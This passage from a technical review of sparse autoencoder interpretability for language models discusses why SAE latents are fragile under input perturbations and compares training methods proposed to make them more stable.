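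The limited evidence from language models doesn't clearly point to interference. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* found only a weak correlation between a latent's sensitivity and its similarity to its nearest neighbour. Bolik and colleagues doubt that interference alone can explain the latents lost when they added adjectives. Neither result is conclusive, because similarity between latents doesn't measure superposition in the network. A cleaner experiment would be to train SAEs on the hidden layers of toy autoencoders with known amounts of superposition, then attack the toy autoencoders' inputs. If superposition causes the fragility, latents should become easier to switch as the number of features per dimension rises, even when the attacks shift h by the same amount.

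### Training more stable SAEs

A method for making SAE latents more stable has to specify which changes should not affect them. Latents that never changed would be stable but useless, and an SAE trained to keep its latents the same under every attack might fail to reflect real changes in the network.

Huang and colleagues penalise the SAE during training when a latent that is active on a text doesn't, on a paraphrase of that text, score sufficiently above the latents just below the cutoff. On 1,712 text pairs not used to choose the method, this raised the sensitivity of rare latents in GPT-2 from 46.7% to 55.5%, with almost no increase in reconstruction error. In their validation tests, widening the gap at the cutoff for every input instead lowered sensitivity by 15.6 points and quadrupled the reconstruction error.

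The benefit depends on the model. Sensitivity rose by 1.7 points in Qwen2.5-1.5B, where it was already 92.9%, and fell by 0.8 points in Gemma 2 9B, where far fewer inputs had a narrow gap at the cutoff. The training pairs are ordinary paraphrases, so the gains don't show whether the latents would resist a deliberate attack.

Chaudhry and colleagues study a different source of instability, the similarity between active latents. For a fixed set of latent directions, they consider the activations that best balance reconstruction against an L1 penalty. If two active latents have a cosine similarity of 0.99, the small difference between their directions determines how to divide the activation between them, so a small change in the input can change these ideal activations by up to 10 times as much. A one-pass encoder that uses the same directions amplifies input changes by a factor of at most 1.41,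 but it can't separate the two latents accurately.

Their remedy adds a penalty on the squared values of the latents and adjusts the L1 penalty for each latent. They prove that the ideal latents then change at a bounded rate, which rules out jumps like the one in the four-latent example. But the bound is loose. With the weight of 0.0001 that they use for Llama 3.1 8B, the squared penalty limits the gain to about 35, and for the pair with similarity 0.99 it reduces the gain only from 10 to 9.8. At an L0 of about 128, their SAE had 39% dead latents, compared with 80% for TopK, but it explained only 47% of the variance in the activations, compared with 66% for TopK. They evaluated reconstruction, dead latents and the geometry of the directions, so the remedy's effect on attacks is an open question.

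Another option would be to penalise the encoder Jacobian, as a contractive autoencoder does. If every encoder direction has unit length, the squared Frobenius norm of the Jacobian, D W_enc, equals the number of active latents, so the penalty amounts to an L0 penalty. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, rare latents were more stable when L0 was lower. But the Jacobian doesn't capture latents switching on or off, which is when the largest changes occur.

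Jacobian sparse autoencoders make the computation inside a block of a language model easier to trace, and are not an application of this idea despite their name. *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (Farnik, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) trains one SAE on the block's input and another on its output. It adds an L1 penalty on the derivatives of the output latents with respect to the input latents, so that each output latent depends on only a few input latents.

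Penalizing the absolute derivatives between latents isn't a robustness method, because sparse derivatives can still be large. Suppose there are two input latents and two output latents. If each output depends only on its own input, with a derivative of 1, the absolute derivatives add up to 2 and the gain, the largest factor by which a small perturbation can grow, is 1. If one output depends on one input with a derivative of 2 and every other derivative is zero, the sum is still 2, but the gain is 2. The penalty is the same in both cases, although an attacker's perturbation can change the outputs twice as much in the second.
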